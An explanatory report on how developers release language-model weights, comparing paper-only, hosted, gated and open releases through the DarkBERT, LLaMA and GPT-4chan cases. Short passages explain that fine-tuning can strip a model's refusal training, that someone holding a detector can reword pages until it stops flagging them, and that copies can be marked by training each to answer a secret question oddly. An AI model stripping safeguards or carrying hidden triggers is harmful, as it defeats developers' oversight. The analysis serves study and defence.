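# Restricted research access or public release of language models, and what leaks such as LLaMA's change

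## What model weights are and how access to them can be given

A language model is a computer program that analyses or writes text by doing arithmetic with a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A developer obtains the weights by training, a long automatic process of trial and correction on a large body of text, and then stores them in a file. Anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can run the model, copy it and change it, so researchers who build a language model have to decide who, if anyone, should get the file. This question came up in 2023 for DarkBERT, a small model that South Korean researchers had trained on pages from the dark web, and for LLaMA, a family of much larger models from Meta whose weights leaked within about a week of being released only to researchers.

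### Weights, training and fine-tuning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a weight as the strength of one connection in a neural network. Data pass through layers of simple calculating units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, then passes on a result. At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is noise.

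A model like LLaMA is trained to predict the next word. The training software shows the model a stretch of real text, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that the trained model generates text by taking a sequence of words, predicting the next one, and repeating the step.

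Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained their largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their code processed about 380 tokens a second on each of 2,048 GPUs, the chips developers usually use to train models. At that rate, one pass through the text takes about 21 days. They report a total of 1,022,362 GPU-hours, equal to almost 117 years on a single GPU.

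Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, and it costs far less than the original training. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that anyone who started from their trained model could reproduce every result in the paper in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised AI processors. Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their largest model on examples of instructions, and its score on a broad multiple-choice exam rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. Fine-tuning produces a derivative model with its own file of altered weights, which its maker can also pass on.

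Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning can undo this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reversing earlier safety fine-tuning among the things a malicious user can do with downloaded weights. It can also happen by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point to research in which harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards. A developer who shares weights therefore can't assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests after the recipient fine-tunes it.

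### Models that write and models that classify

LLaMA is a generative model. It produces text from left to right, and each prediction can use only the words that came before. BERT, which Devlin and colleagues at Google published in 2018, is a different kind of model, called an encoder. They randomly selected 15% of the tokens in the training text, hid most of the selected tokens, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. In "she poured the ___ into a cup", for example, both "poured" and "cup" help the model predict the missing word.

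Using the context on both sides of a word helps with tasks where the whole text is already available. To turn BERT into a classifier, a researcher adds one output layer and fine-tunes the model on labelled examples. The model can then sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or mark the sentence in an article that answers a question. BERT is poorly suited to writing text, because the words to the right don't exist yet. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) advises against using it for this purpose, but notes that small models of this kind are still used as general tools.

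The difference matters for release decisions because someone who wants to mass-produce phishing messages needs a model that writes fluently, which an encoder such as DarkBERT doesn't do. It could still help someone with bad aims search or sort material. Developers need to consider what their particular model does before applying conclusions from debates about chatbots.

### What a licence adds

A licence gives legal permission to use the weights under set conditions. Meta offered LLaMA under a licence for noncommercial research. Other developers let anyone download the file but forbid certain uses, as the BigScience research community did with its model BLOOM. A developer can sue a person or company that breaches the conditions, but the conditions don't technically prevent anyone from running the file.

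In this report, "open weights" means weights that anyone may download, whatever the licence allows. "Open source" is a stricter label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for releases that include training code and data under permissive terms, and notes that Meta's later Llama models, which anyone can download, typically don't meet that definition. Announcements often use terms about release more loosely. Meta wrote in February 2023 that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but said a few paragraphs later that it would grant access case by case.

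### The four access options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Other authors use more levels. For a research model, four options cover most of what a developer needs to decide, because they differ in where the weights end up.

| Option | Who can use the model | Who can alter it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
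|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | The developer | The developer | Nothing to withdraw: no outsider has access |
| Hosted access | Anyone the host admits | The developer; users only through tools the host provides | Yes, by closing accounts or the whole service |
| Gated download | Approved recipients, on their own machines | Every recipient | Only by legal demand, with no sure way to check |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power | No |

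In a paper-only release, the developer describes the model but does not release the weights. DeepMind did this with its language models Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google with its image generator Imagen. Outsiders see only the results the developer chose to publish, and Solaiman warns that these can be cherry-picked and reveal little about a system's biases. A sufficiently detailed paper also helps others build a similar model, though they still have to pay for the training. Solaiman lists technical papers and training code among the components that make replication easier, and notes that developers sometimes withhold these too.

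With **hosted access**, the model stays on machines that belong to the developer or to a host the developer trusts. Users type into a web page or have their own programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the model's output. Because every request passes through the host's machines, the host can log and filter requests, limit how many each user sends, and cut off accounts. Users can change the model only in ways the host allows. In August 2023, for example, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in generative AI, described this as a notable exception at the time.

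A developer that hosts its model can withdraw access to it, although users keep whatever output they have saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and says that the method can spread capabilities even from closed models. The student imitates the teacher but does not obtain its weights. The main drawback of hosting is that it limits research. Tse and colleagues point out that some work on how models function internally needs direct access to the weights, which an API alone does not give.

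**Gated download.** Applicants tell the developer who they are and what they want to study, and those it approves can download the weights. They can then do nearly everything the developer can, including running the model in private, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and copying it. The developer can reject later applicants, end a recipient's licence and demand deletion, but it has no technical means of checking whether any copies remain.

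Solaiman judged this kind of gate "unreliable as a technical mechanism" in February 2023, the month Meta announced LLaMA. Researchers share things with colleagues in the same circles, and the developer can't fully monitor whether a recipient lends out a password or sends the weights to someone else. A leak is the spread of weights beyond the approved recipients without the developer's permission. Solaiman still considered the gate a useful barrier because it makes the model harder to pass around. It reduces the number of people who get the weights early, but a developer who needs more than that needs a different option.

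**Open weights.** Anyone may download the file without applying for access. Researchers gain the most from this arrangement because they can repeat one another's experiments, adapt the model to languages its makers neglected, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. According to Tse and colleagues, the developer loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse, and trace a harmful use back to its source.

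Developers can also move between these options over time. In a staged release, they publish smaller or safer versions first and watch what happens. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

### Why weights are easy to copy

The size of a weights file follows from a multiplication:

file size = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes. LLaMA's largest version has 65.2 billion weights, so it takes up about 130 gigabytes (GB), and the smallest, with 6.7 billion, takes up about 13 GB. Users can shrink the file by quantisation, which means storing each weight with less precision. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the smallest version needs about 3.4 GB. Working files are nearer 4 GB because they also hold the scaling factors that convert the rounded values back into usable ones. The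 rounding reduces the model's accuracy somewhat.

| Model | Weights | Size at two bytes each | Size at four bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 340 million | 0.7 GB | 0.2 GB |
| LLaMA, smallest | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
| LLaMA, second | 13.0 billion | 26.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA, third | 32.5 billion | 65.0 GB | 16.3 GB |
| LLaMA, largest | 65.2 billion | 130.4 GB | 32.6 GB |

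Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the 13.4 GB file takes about 18 minutes to download and the 130.4 GB file about three hours, whereas training the larger model took three weeks on 2,048 GPUs. Someone who copies the file gets a model that works exactly as well as the original, without paying for training or needing any of the training text. The smaller versions can also run without a data centre. Touvron and colleagues ran the 13-billion-weight model on a single GPU.

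Models have since grown much larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight language model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would come to 5.6 terabytes. Even that would cross the same connection in a little over five days. Running the model is harder, because many GPUs have to hold the weights in memory at once. Tse and colleagues conclude that, for the largest open-weight models, the danger of deliberate misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That seems right for those models, but the makers of a research model with a few billion weights can take little reassurance from it, because a hobbyist can run such a model at home.

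### Publication cannot be undone

A developer can publish a restricted model later but can't restrict a model after publishing it, because by then an unknown number of people hold copies. People who disagree about what to publish agree on this. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk that open weights pose. They aren't hostile to openness, since Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote their framework, publishes open-weight models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which argues that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, also says that open release has no "undo" function.

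Websites that host model files, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take published weights down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined person can still find the weights if someone has saved them or posted them elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix once weights are published. If users can only reach a model through a host's servers, the host can fix a flaw for everyone at once. With published weights, the developer can only offer a new version, and Seger and colleagues note that anyone exploiting the flaw has a reason to keep the old one.

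This doesn't show that restriction is the better choice. Restriction delays researchers who would have used the weights, and being unable to reverse a release hardly matters for a model too weak to do much damage. The developer can also choose between restriction and release only while the restriction holds. Under hosted access, the weights never leave the host in normal use, so the developer keeps that choice for as long as the host's security lasts. But under a gated download, every recipient has a complete copy, and any one of them can make the release permanent by sharing it publicly.

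## What the makers of DarkBERT released and held back

DarkBERT is an encoder for text from the dark web, the part of the internet that search engines do not index and that people reach through special software such as Tor. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, built it with S2W, a company that sells intelligence about cyber threats. Jin, Jang and colleagues announced it in *DarkBERT* (May 2023). They published the paper, withheld the training text and one version of the model, and offered a second version to academic researchers who applied for it. The common account that they simply didn't publish the model leaves out this second version.

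### How the team built two versions

BERT was trained on English from Wikipedia and books, but people on the dark web write differently. A seller there who mentions the fashion brand Philipp Plein usually means an MDMA pill stamped with its logo. Jin and colleagues wanted a model trained on enough of this language to help security analysts sort through it.

DarkBERT's makers started from public lists of dark-web addresses and ran a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The crawler kept only text so that the team would not store illegal images. After selecting the pages in English, they had around 6.1 million pages.

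To remove text that was useless for training, the team dropped pages shorter than 500 characters, mostly error messages and login screens, and pages longer than 10,000, mostly keyword lists. That left 5.43 million pages. A simple BERT classifier sorted these by topic, putting 41.7% under pornography and less than 1% each under gambling and weapons. The team then deleted random pages from the largest topics so that they wouldn't dominate, and removed duplicates. About 1.73 million pages remained, or 5.83 GB of text.

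The team made a second, masked corpus from this raw one by using software to replace identifying details with placeholders. Every email address, for example, became the same marker. The software did the same for phone numbers, web addresses, IP addresses (which identify machines on a network) and addresses for three cryptocurrencies. It also replaced any unbroken string of 38 characters or more, because nearly all strings that long were file fingerprints or noise. The masked corpus was 5.20 GB. This masking is permanent, unlike the temporary hiding of words in BERT's training.

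Jin and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a public model much like BERT but trained for longer on more text. They continued its training twice with identical settings, once on each corpus. Each run took about 15 days on four GPUs, or roughly 1,450 GPU-hours, about 1/700 of what the largest LLaMA model needed. S2W's *AI Language Model Specialized in Darkweb (DarkBERT)* (2023) gives the number of GPUs as eight, which would double the total. The result is also tiny by current standards. The version of RoBERTa that they used has about 125 million weights, so the file takes up a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes per weight.

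### What they shared, and with whom

The release plan changed between the two versions of the paper, or at least became more specific. In the May 2023 preprint, Jin and colleagues wrote that they would release only the masked version "once the model is made publicly available", and promised details at the conference where they were to present the work. In the conference version, they replaced the words about public availability with a footnote directing researchers to a form on S2W's website, where they can request the model and the datasets for the security tasks.

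One of the authors explained the delay in a comment on Hugging Face's page for *DarkBERT* (2023). The author wrote that the team intended to release the model but, because of the ethical implications, was still working on a consent form that would limit access to academic research, which the author expected to be finished by early July. In a later reply, the author pointed readers to the request page and told an applicant who had used a private email address that they could apply again.

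| Item | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Paper, including the training settings | Published |
| Text corpus, raw and masked | Withheld |
| Model trained on raw text | Withheld |
| Model trained on masked text | Available to approved academic applicants |
| Datasets for the security tasks | Available on request |

S2W later put the masked model on Hugging Face as a gated download and approved some applicants. A user called hamirii reported in *darkBERT* that they had received access, and another replied that they had tried without success. By mid-2024 the model's page carried a standard Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which rules out commercial use.

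That licence is hard to reconcile with restricted access, because it lets anyone who has the material share it for non-commercial purposes. PromptLayer's *DarkBERT*, a third-party catalogue entry and a weak source, describes stricter terms: an institutional email address, manual review of each application and a ban on redistribution. If that is right, the access agreement forbade sharing that the licence label permitted, and a recipient who had forgotten the agreement could have shared the file in good faith.

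### Could the model have revealed personal data?

Jin and colleagues said they masked the text and withheld the raw model because the data was sensitive. Dark-web pages contain stolen records and private contact details, and a model can sometimes memorise parts of its training text. Whether those parts can be recovered from an encoder has to be tested, and they cited the study that had examined this most directly, on medical records.

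In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital could safely share a BERT model trained on its patients' notes. They used about 1.25 million notes on 27,906 patients from a public database of intensive-care records. The database's makers had already removed the names, so Lehman and colleagues gave each patient a random new one and trained BERT on the altered notes. They then acted as attackers who knew a patient's name and wanted the diagnosis.

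In the simplest attack, the researchers gave the model a sentence stating that a named person was a patient with some condition, hid the condition, and ranked the possible answers by how well each fitted according to the model. They measured success by the chance that a condition the patient had would rank above one the patient didn't have, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.614 on official diagnosis codes. Ranking the conditions by how common they were, without considering the patient, would have scored 0.926.

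Next they trained a second classifier on the model's internal representation of a name and a condition together. It scored 0.917, but it scored 0.932 with the name left out, so it had learned which conditions are common and nothing useful about individuals. The model also didn't reveal which patients' names were in its training data. A test for this scored 0.508, about the same as for an ordinary BERT that had never been trained on the notes.

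These attacks may have failed partly because only 0.3% of sentences in the notes mention a patient's surname. Lehman and colleagues therefore trained another model on notes in which every sentence began with the patient's name, and most of the attacks still failed.

The exception was an attack that other researchers had used to extract memorised text from GPT-2. Lehman and colleagues used BERT to generate 500,000 passages, although it isn't designed for generating text, and picked out the names that seemed most distinctive of the clinical training. For the model trained with a name in every sentence, 84 of the top 100 names belonged to patients in the data. For the model trained on the ordinary notes, 16 did, compared with 34 for a BERT that hadn't been trained on the notes. They warn that their name-spotting software often counted ordinary words such as "young" as names. When the model trained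 on ordinary notes put a patient's name and a condition in the same sentence, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, but they couldn't tell whether this was due to memorisation or to the condition being common.

They called the results of this last attack inconclusive and advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified data. Jin and colleagues took a similar position, noting that simple methods had failed on the clinical model but better ones might succeed.

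The clinical result is mildly reassuring about DarkBERT, which is the same kind of model, but its training text is different. Doctors rarely write a patient's name in a note, whereas some dark-web pages exist to publish names and addresses, and a seller may repeat one contact address on every page of a shop. Repetition made the model reveal names in the last experiment. Jin and colleagues report no attempt to extract anything from the raw model, so nobody outside the team knows whether it would have leaked personal data. Withholding it was a sensible precaution with little downside.

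The published evidence that the masked model is safe is limited. Jin and colleagues write that "extensive testing" with hidden-word prompts and searches for related words showed that inferring sensitive information from it was infeasible, but they don't give the number of prompts, the kinds of information they looked for or the results. Such a test can catch a model that readily completes a known person's email address, but it can't rule out leaks under other prompts or stronger attacks. The clinical study had already found that generating text gave less clear results than filling in blanks.

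The masking also has gaps. It catches details with a recognisable pattern, such as email addresses, but the placeholders that Jin and colleagues describe do not cover people's names, street addresses or payment card numbers. The 38-character rule would not normally catch these either. If the crawl included a leaked customer list, the masked version may well have been trained on the names in it.

### What researchers lost

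The team tested both versions, so some of what applicants missed can be measured. The F1 scores below, which have a maximum of 100, combine the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the model finds.

| Task | Best public model tested | DarkBERT, raw (withheld) | DarkBERT, masked (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pages by topic, CoDA dataset | 93.31 | 94.25 | 94.29 |
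| Sorting pages by topic, DUTA dataset | 78.63 | 80.01 | 79.98 |
| Detecting ransomware leak sites | 72.77 | 79.98 | 84.11 |
| Detecting noteworthy forum threads | 28.81 | 52.85 | 54.17 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because the team had both versions sort the same masked pages, with capital letters kept. The two versions scored practically the same. When the team repeated the test in lower case, the raw version scored 0.04 points higher on CoDA and the masked version scored 0.22 points higher on DUTA. Neither version beats ordinary RoBERTa by much.

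The third task was to recognise sites where ransomware gangs post data stolen from companies that won't pay. The masked version scored four points higher than the raw one, but this time it read masked pages while the raw version read raw pages, so the gain could come from the training or from the cleaner pages. Results from other models don't settle which, because RoBERTa did eight points better on masked pages and the two BERT models did slightly worse. The dataset also had only 105 leak-site pages, against 679 others, so a handful of pages could change the score noticeably.

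For the last task, two analysts from a threat intelligence company marked 249 of 1,873 threads on a hacking forum as deserving attention, for example because someone was sharing a company's confidential files. The inputs differed here as well, and Jin and colleagues point out that masking removes some useful clues. A web address can show that the victim is a leading global company, which often makes a thread important.

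A follow-up study by several of the same people suggests that this kind of loss occurs but is small. In *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me*, Jang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on cybersecurity articles in several ways. For one version, they replaced web addresses, file fingerprints and similar items with placeholders, much as DarkBERT's makers had done. After fine-tuning, this model did better on all three of their tasks than one trained on the unaltered text. But when they asked the models to restore hidden technical terms near such items, it was right 43.8% of the time, against 46.0% for the other model.

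So an applicant who received the masked model lost very little performance on any task the team measured. The withheld corpus is a bigger loss, because without it other researchers can't check what the filters removed, look for personal data that the masking missed, or train a newer kind of model on the same text. They would have to crawl the dark web themselves, which brings legal and ethical problems.

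### What a criminal could do with an encoder

A second argument for restricting access is the risk of misuse. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Into the Abyss* accepts that a bot like DarkBERT could be used maliciously, for example to help criminals find stolen data. This is plausible, because a classifier that spots forum threads about leaked files works equally well for an analyst who wants to warn the victim and a buyer who wants the files.

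The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. Anyone can fine-tune RoBERTa to sort pages by topic and get within about a point of DarkBERT. DarkBERT's advantage is larger in detecting noteworthy forum threads, but even there the masked model found only 45% of them. A criminal who spends time on these forums already knows the slang and can use the search box. A model trained on that slang is most useful to outsiders with thousands of threads to read, who are mainly investigators.

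The gate could be more useful against a kind of misuse that Jin and colleagues don't mention. Someone who holds a detector's weights can test pages against it in private and reword them until it stops flagging them. A ransomware gang might care about this if the security industry relied on DarkBERT, and S2W's customers do rely on it to some extent. The company has said that DarkBERT backs two of its products, Xarvis and Quaxar. S2W's *Beyond General LLMs* (2025) describes the model as integrated into the company's AI products, where it tracks ransomware groups and sorts illicit pages. According to the World Economic Forum's company profile, *S2W*, its customers range from international investigative agencies to global enterprises.

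The same fact gives S2W a commercial interest in restriction. A non-commercial licence bars rivals from building DarkBERT into competing products, and withholding the corpus makes the model harder to copy. Nothing in the authors' statements shows that this was their motive, however, and there is some evidence against it. In the follow-up study, Jang and colleagues trained CyBERTuned on public security articles and publicly released its weights, code and training resources, even though S2W also uses that model in its products. If S2W had restricted DarkBERT to keep it from competitors, it would have had the same reason to withhold CyBERTuned, so the difference in training data looks like the better explanation.

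The team may not have applied one standard to all personal data. The public articles contained about 900 email addresses per million words, and the CyBERTuned training method deliberately hid pieces of email and web addresses and taught the model to restore them. Presumably the team thought that addresses in published security reports needed less protection than those on the dark web, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

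Restricting access to DarkBERT also does little to stop a determined and well-funded imitator. Jin and colleagues published their filtering rules and training settings, the starting model is public, and the computing is cheap. An imitator would still have to collect millions of dark-web pages, which takes skill and patience that plenty of criminals have.

### The FraudGPT seller's claim

In August 2023, about a month after the DarkBERT team had expected to open its request form, the seller of FraudGPT, a chatbot aimed at fraudsters, claimed to have the model. The security company SlashNext reported the claim after one of its researchers posed as a customer. If the seller was telling the truth, DarkBERT had leaked almost immediately, even though access was meant to be limited to academics.

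The seller presented DarkBERT as a new bot of his own, but also as the South Korean researchers' model, to which he said he had gained access. The second claim is very hard to believe, because he was advertising a chatbot that would converse with its user and help with attacks.

DarkBERT can't do that because it is an encoder. S2W's *AI Language Model Specialized in Cybersecurity (CyBERTuned)* (2024) contrasts encoders with conversational models such as ChatGPT. The user sends DarkBERT a sentence with a word missing and gets back a list of candidates. In one of the team's demonstrations, it filled the gap in a drug advertisement with words such as "pills", "oxy" and "champagne".

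People who found DarkBERT through its official page also mistook it for a chatbot. In *Can I Chat With DarkBERT*, Joelprakash04 asked other Hugging Face users for help because the chat wouldn't work. To turn DarkBERT into a chatbot, the seller would have had to add a part that generates text and train it at length. It would have been far easier to start from a generative model already in circulation and give it DarkBERT's sinister name, which had been widely shared on social media since May.

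His claim is poor evidence that an impostor got access to DarkBERT, since the product he described wasn't DarkBERT. He could still have had the file. An impostor with a university email address might have obtained it, and that would be hard to detect.

### GPT-4chan, published first and restricted afterwards

A model that really could produce harmful text had come out a year earlier, with no restrictions on access. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning the open-weight generative model GPT-J on several years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racist and antisemitic abuse. He let bots post its output on the same board, where other users at first mistook them for people, and he put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

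After strong criticism from other researchers, Hugging Face blocked access to the model. People who had already downloaded it kept their copies.

DarkBERT and GPT-4chan both learned from text that most people would find repellent. GPT-4chan is the more dangerous model, though DarkBERT's name sounds worse, because GPT-4chan writes abuse on request, while DarkBERT mostly helps to sort pages that someone else has written. Yet GPT-4chan had weaker protection because its maker restricted access only after people complained about the release. DarkBERT's makers settled the terms of access before they shared the model with anyone else.

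## How gated downloads and hosted access work for researchers

Developers can restrict a research model without building their own system, because Hugging Face offers a gate to every developer. S2W used it to release the masked DarkBERT. *Gated models*, Hugging Face's instructions for the gate, lists early research models awaiting a wider release as a common use. A developer can set up the gate in a few clicks and decides how much it checks.

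### From application to download

Anyone can download a model from Hugging Face unless its developer turns on access requests. Applicants then have to log in, open the model's page and agree to share their username and email address. The developer can add questions and tick-boxes to the form. Hugging Face's sample form has fields for company, country and intended use, and a tick-box for agreeing to use the model only non-commercially.

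The form doesn't confirm that the answers are true. Hugging Face admits applicants as soon as they submit the form, unless the developer switches to manual approval. "Gated" can therefore mean that someone reads each application, or that anyone with an email address can download the weights within a minute. Automatic approval makes the weights practically open and gives the developer only a list of names.

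With manual approval, each request waits until the developer accepts or rejects it. Developers can also vet applicants elsewhere and use a script to admit the approved usernames. For example, Meta took applications for the first release of Llama 2 on its own website.

Hugging Face always grants access to individual users rather than whole organisations, so five members of a laboratory need five approvals. The developer can therefore see who asked for the weights, and can remove a student who has left without shutting out everyone else. But any approved member can save the weights on the laboratory's shared server, where colleagues who never applied can open them.

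One approval can also cover several models. Organisations that pay for Hugging Face's enterprise service can group their models, and according to its *Gating Group Collections*, a person approved for one model in a group gets access to all the others, including any added later. A developer who vetted someone for a harmless model could therefore give them access to a riskier one a year later without reviewing the application again.

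Approved users download the files in a browser or with a program that uses an access token, which works like a password. The developer can see each user's name and email address, along with the status and time of their request, and can withdraw access at any time without notice. Withdrawal stops further downloads, but the copy on the user's disk keeps working.

### How PhysioNet vets medical researchers

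PhysioNet, a website that distributes medical research data, requires much more. Most of its data is open, but its *What is credentialing?* describes two checks for sensitive collections such as MIMIC, the intensive-care records on which Lehman and colleagues trained their clinical BERT.

To be credentialed, applicants submit information about themselves and their research, and a staff member verifies that they have a legitimate interest in the data. PhysioNet may email a reference, and it advises applicants to add an institutional email address or a researcher profile that shows where they work. Separately, applicants take a free online course on research with human data and submit the report. MIMIC's instructions recommend that approved researchers work with the records in the cloud, but researchers may also download them.

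Before getting data from PhysioNet, researchers sign an agreement to use it only for lawful scientific research and to share their code if they openly publish results. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the researcher's obligations continue. PhysioNet forbids sharing the data within a team or a class, so every student needs separate approval. Researchers may analyse the data with a language model on their own machines, but if they use an outside service, it must not retain the data.

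Some developers use Hugging Face's gated downloads to make similar checks. To get access to one gated dataset, researchers must submit the same training certificate that PhysioNet requires and a link the owners can use to verify it. The forum post *Gated Models* explains that Stanford's Shah Lab asks for valid ethics training before giving access to its medical models.

These checks make it harder to apply under a false name and make the rules clear to honest researchers. They don't test whether an applicant can keep a file secure, so a careful scientist with a badly protected laptop would pass them all.

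### Whether marked copies can identify who leaked

A developer could give each recipient a slightly different file. Tiny changes to a few thousand weights have no noticeable effect on the output, and the pattern of changes works as a serial number. Fourteen yes-or-no choices give 16,384 patterns, enough for a large programme, and the developer can repeat the pattern throughout the file in case part of it is lost. If the weights turn up on a public website, the developer can compare them with its records to identify whose copy leaked.

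Hugging Face's gate gives every approved user the same files, so the developer would have to distribute marked copies some other way. Quantising a model to four bits can also erase marks made by small changes to the weights, because it rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. Fine-tuning blurs the marks as well, and two recipients can compare their copies to see exactly where the files differ.

A more durable way to mark each copy is to train it to give a hidden response. The developer fine-tunes each recipient's copy to give an odd answer to a different secret question. An encoder like DarkBERT, for example, could be trained to always fill the blank in a nonsense sentence with the same word. The developer can then test a suspicious online service just by asking the question. But each recipient's copy needs a separate training run, and later fine-tuning can remove the hidden response.

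Even an intact mark identifies only the account that received the file. The recipient may have posted it, a colleague may have copied it from a shared server, or a thief may have taken it. A mark is more useful as a deterrent, because recipients who know that a leak would be traced to their account have a reason to protect the weights, but it doesn't help the developer recover them after a leak.

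### How the number of recipients affects the risk

Suppose that each recipient has the same chance q of leaking the weights over some period, deliberately or through carelessness. The chance that a particular recipient doesn't leak them is 1 − q. If the recipients behave independently, the chance that none of n recipients does is 1 − q multiplied by itself n times. The chance P of at least one leak is therefore:

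P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance of a leak per recipient (q) | 20 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These values of q are invented for illustration. If q is 0.1%, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 recipients. To keep the total risk at about 1% with 10,000 recipients, a developer would need a q of around one in a million. A form and an email check seem very unlikely to achieve that.

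The formula also holds only if leaks are independent. A flaw in one widely used server could expose many copies at once, and news about a model could tempt several recipients to leak it in the same week. If leaks cluster like this while the average q stays the same, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives, because several of the leaks happen together.

Treating q as fixed is probably the more serious mistake, because q rises with demand for the model. Few people outside the security industry have a use for an encoder that sorts forum threads. A general text generator such as LLaMA, for which Meta also vetted applicants, appeals to hobbyists, companies and criminals, so friends ask recipients for copies and thieves have more reason to look for one. It also attracts more applicants, so n and q tend to rise together. The risk also grows with time, because a file that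 recipients keep can still leak years later.

### Whom the gates delay or exclude

Developers can reduce the risk by approving fewer people, but then legitimate researchers lose access. PhysioNet says approval typically takes one to two weeks. A slow reference can hold up an application, and in April 2022 a rush of applicants led PhysioNet (2022) to warn of delays of up to 45 days, which could take up much of a student's summer project.

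Approval rates would show how many people the gates exclude, but neither PhysioNet nor Hugging Face gives any in its instructions. Developers on Hugging Face could easily calculate their own approval rates, because the site lets them download a list of every request and its outcome. Without such figures, the evidence about exclusion consists mostly of complaints.

In SrikrishnanRameshbabu's *Academic access for DeepSpot M?*, a research fellow at Dana-Farber and Harvard wrote that a biomedical laboratory had denied him access to its model, probably because he had given too little detail. He explained his prostate cancer research in public, and the laboratory gave him access. A doctoral student in Seoul then posted a similar request, saying he needed the model as a comparison for a conference paper, but his post shows no reply.

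People without an institution have less to offer as proof. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, landrock0720, who had applied as an independent researcher, asked Meta to manually review a refused request for SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a learner in France reported that repeated refusals were blocking coursework they had paid for. The learner asked whether Meta required an institutional affiliation, which its licence didn't mention, and whether they could appeal.

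These cases can't show how common refusals are, because people who got access quickly have no reason to post about it. They do point to a flaw in the procedure, which is that a user rejected on Hugging Face can't apply for the same model again, even if the only problem was an incomplete form. Shah Lab's post adds that the lab had no way to show applicants why it had rejected them, because the software had a field for the reason but didn't display it on the applicant's page. A rejected applicant's only remaining option may be to appeal publicly to the developer, who may not answer.

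### How hosted access works

With hosted access, an approved researcher gets an account instead of a copy of the model's weights. The researcher signs in or attaches a key to each request. If the host finds misuse in its logs and closes the account, the researcher has no copy of the weights to keep running.

Shevlane (2022) made the best-known case for this arrangement in *Structured Access*. He starts from the fact that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A hosted service can let people use a model without giving them what they would need to rebuild it.

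Shevlane argues that developers can't get the same control by publishing some parts of a model and withholding others. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried about offensive output and released the weights without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This blocked harmless text as well as offensive text, and users who found replacement code online could produce both.

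DarkBERT's makers also withheld part of their work, but this criticism applies less to them. Shevlane accepts that selective disclosure suits factual information, such as medical records, because the owner can share some facts and keep others private. Masking an email address before training is an example, and if the masking works, no one can recover the address from the released weights.

A host can apply two kinds of control. **Use controls** determine who may use the model and for what. For GPT-3, OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and decided case by case on sensitive uses such as writing social media posts. A host that doesn't want its model to give medical diagnoses can refuse people who ask for that use, without removing medicine from the training text. **Modification and reproduction controls** stop people from altering or rebuilding the model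 to get around those rules. For example, a quota on requests slows down anyone trying to train an imitation on the model's answers.

Developers have tried to build similar protection into weights that users hold themselves. Shevlane describes models that need a secret key to work well, and others designed to break if anyone changes their weights. He thinks such protection is hard to achieve because the user controls the computer.

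One objection to hosting is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each person use it as they like but gives the public no say in how people use it, and that those who already have power may benefit most. An employee, for example, can't simply put the boss under AI surveillance. He suggests that governments could regulate the hosts and require them to give outside researchers some minimum access.

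That addresses a general worry about power better than it addresses a researcher's practical worry that a host can close the account of someone whose findings embarrass it. A researcher who holds the weights can carry on. Regulation would help only where a government had passed it.

Running a service is also a burden for a small laboratory. Shevlane proposes a shared platform that would host models for many developers, where experts would decide what access each user gets. Computing for DarkBERT would cost little because the model is so small. It would be harder to find people to check applications and watch for misuse for as long as the service ran.

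### Why some studies need more than answers

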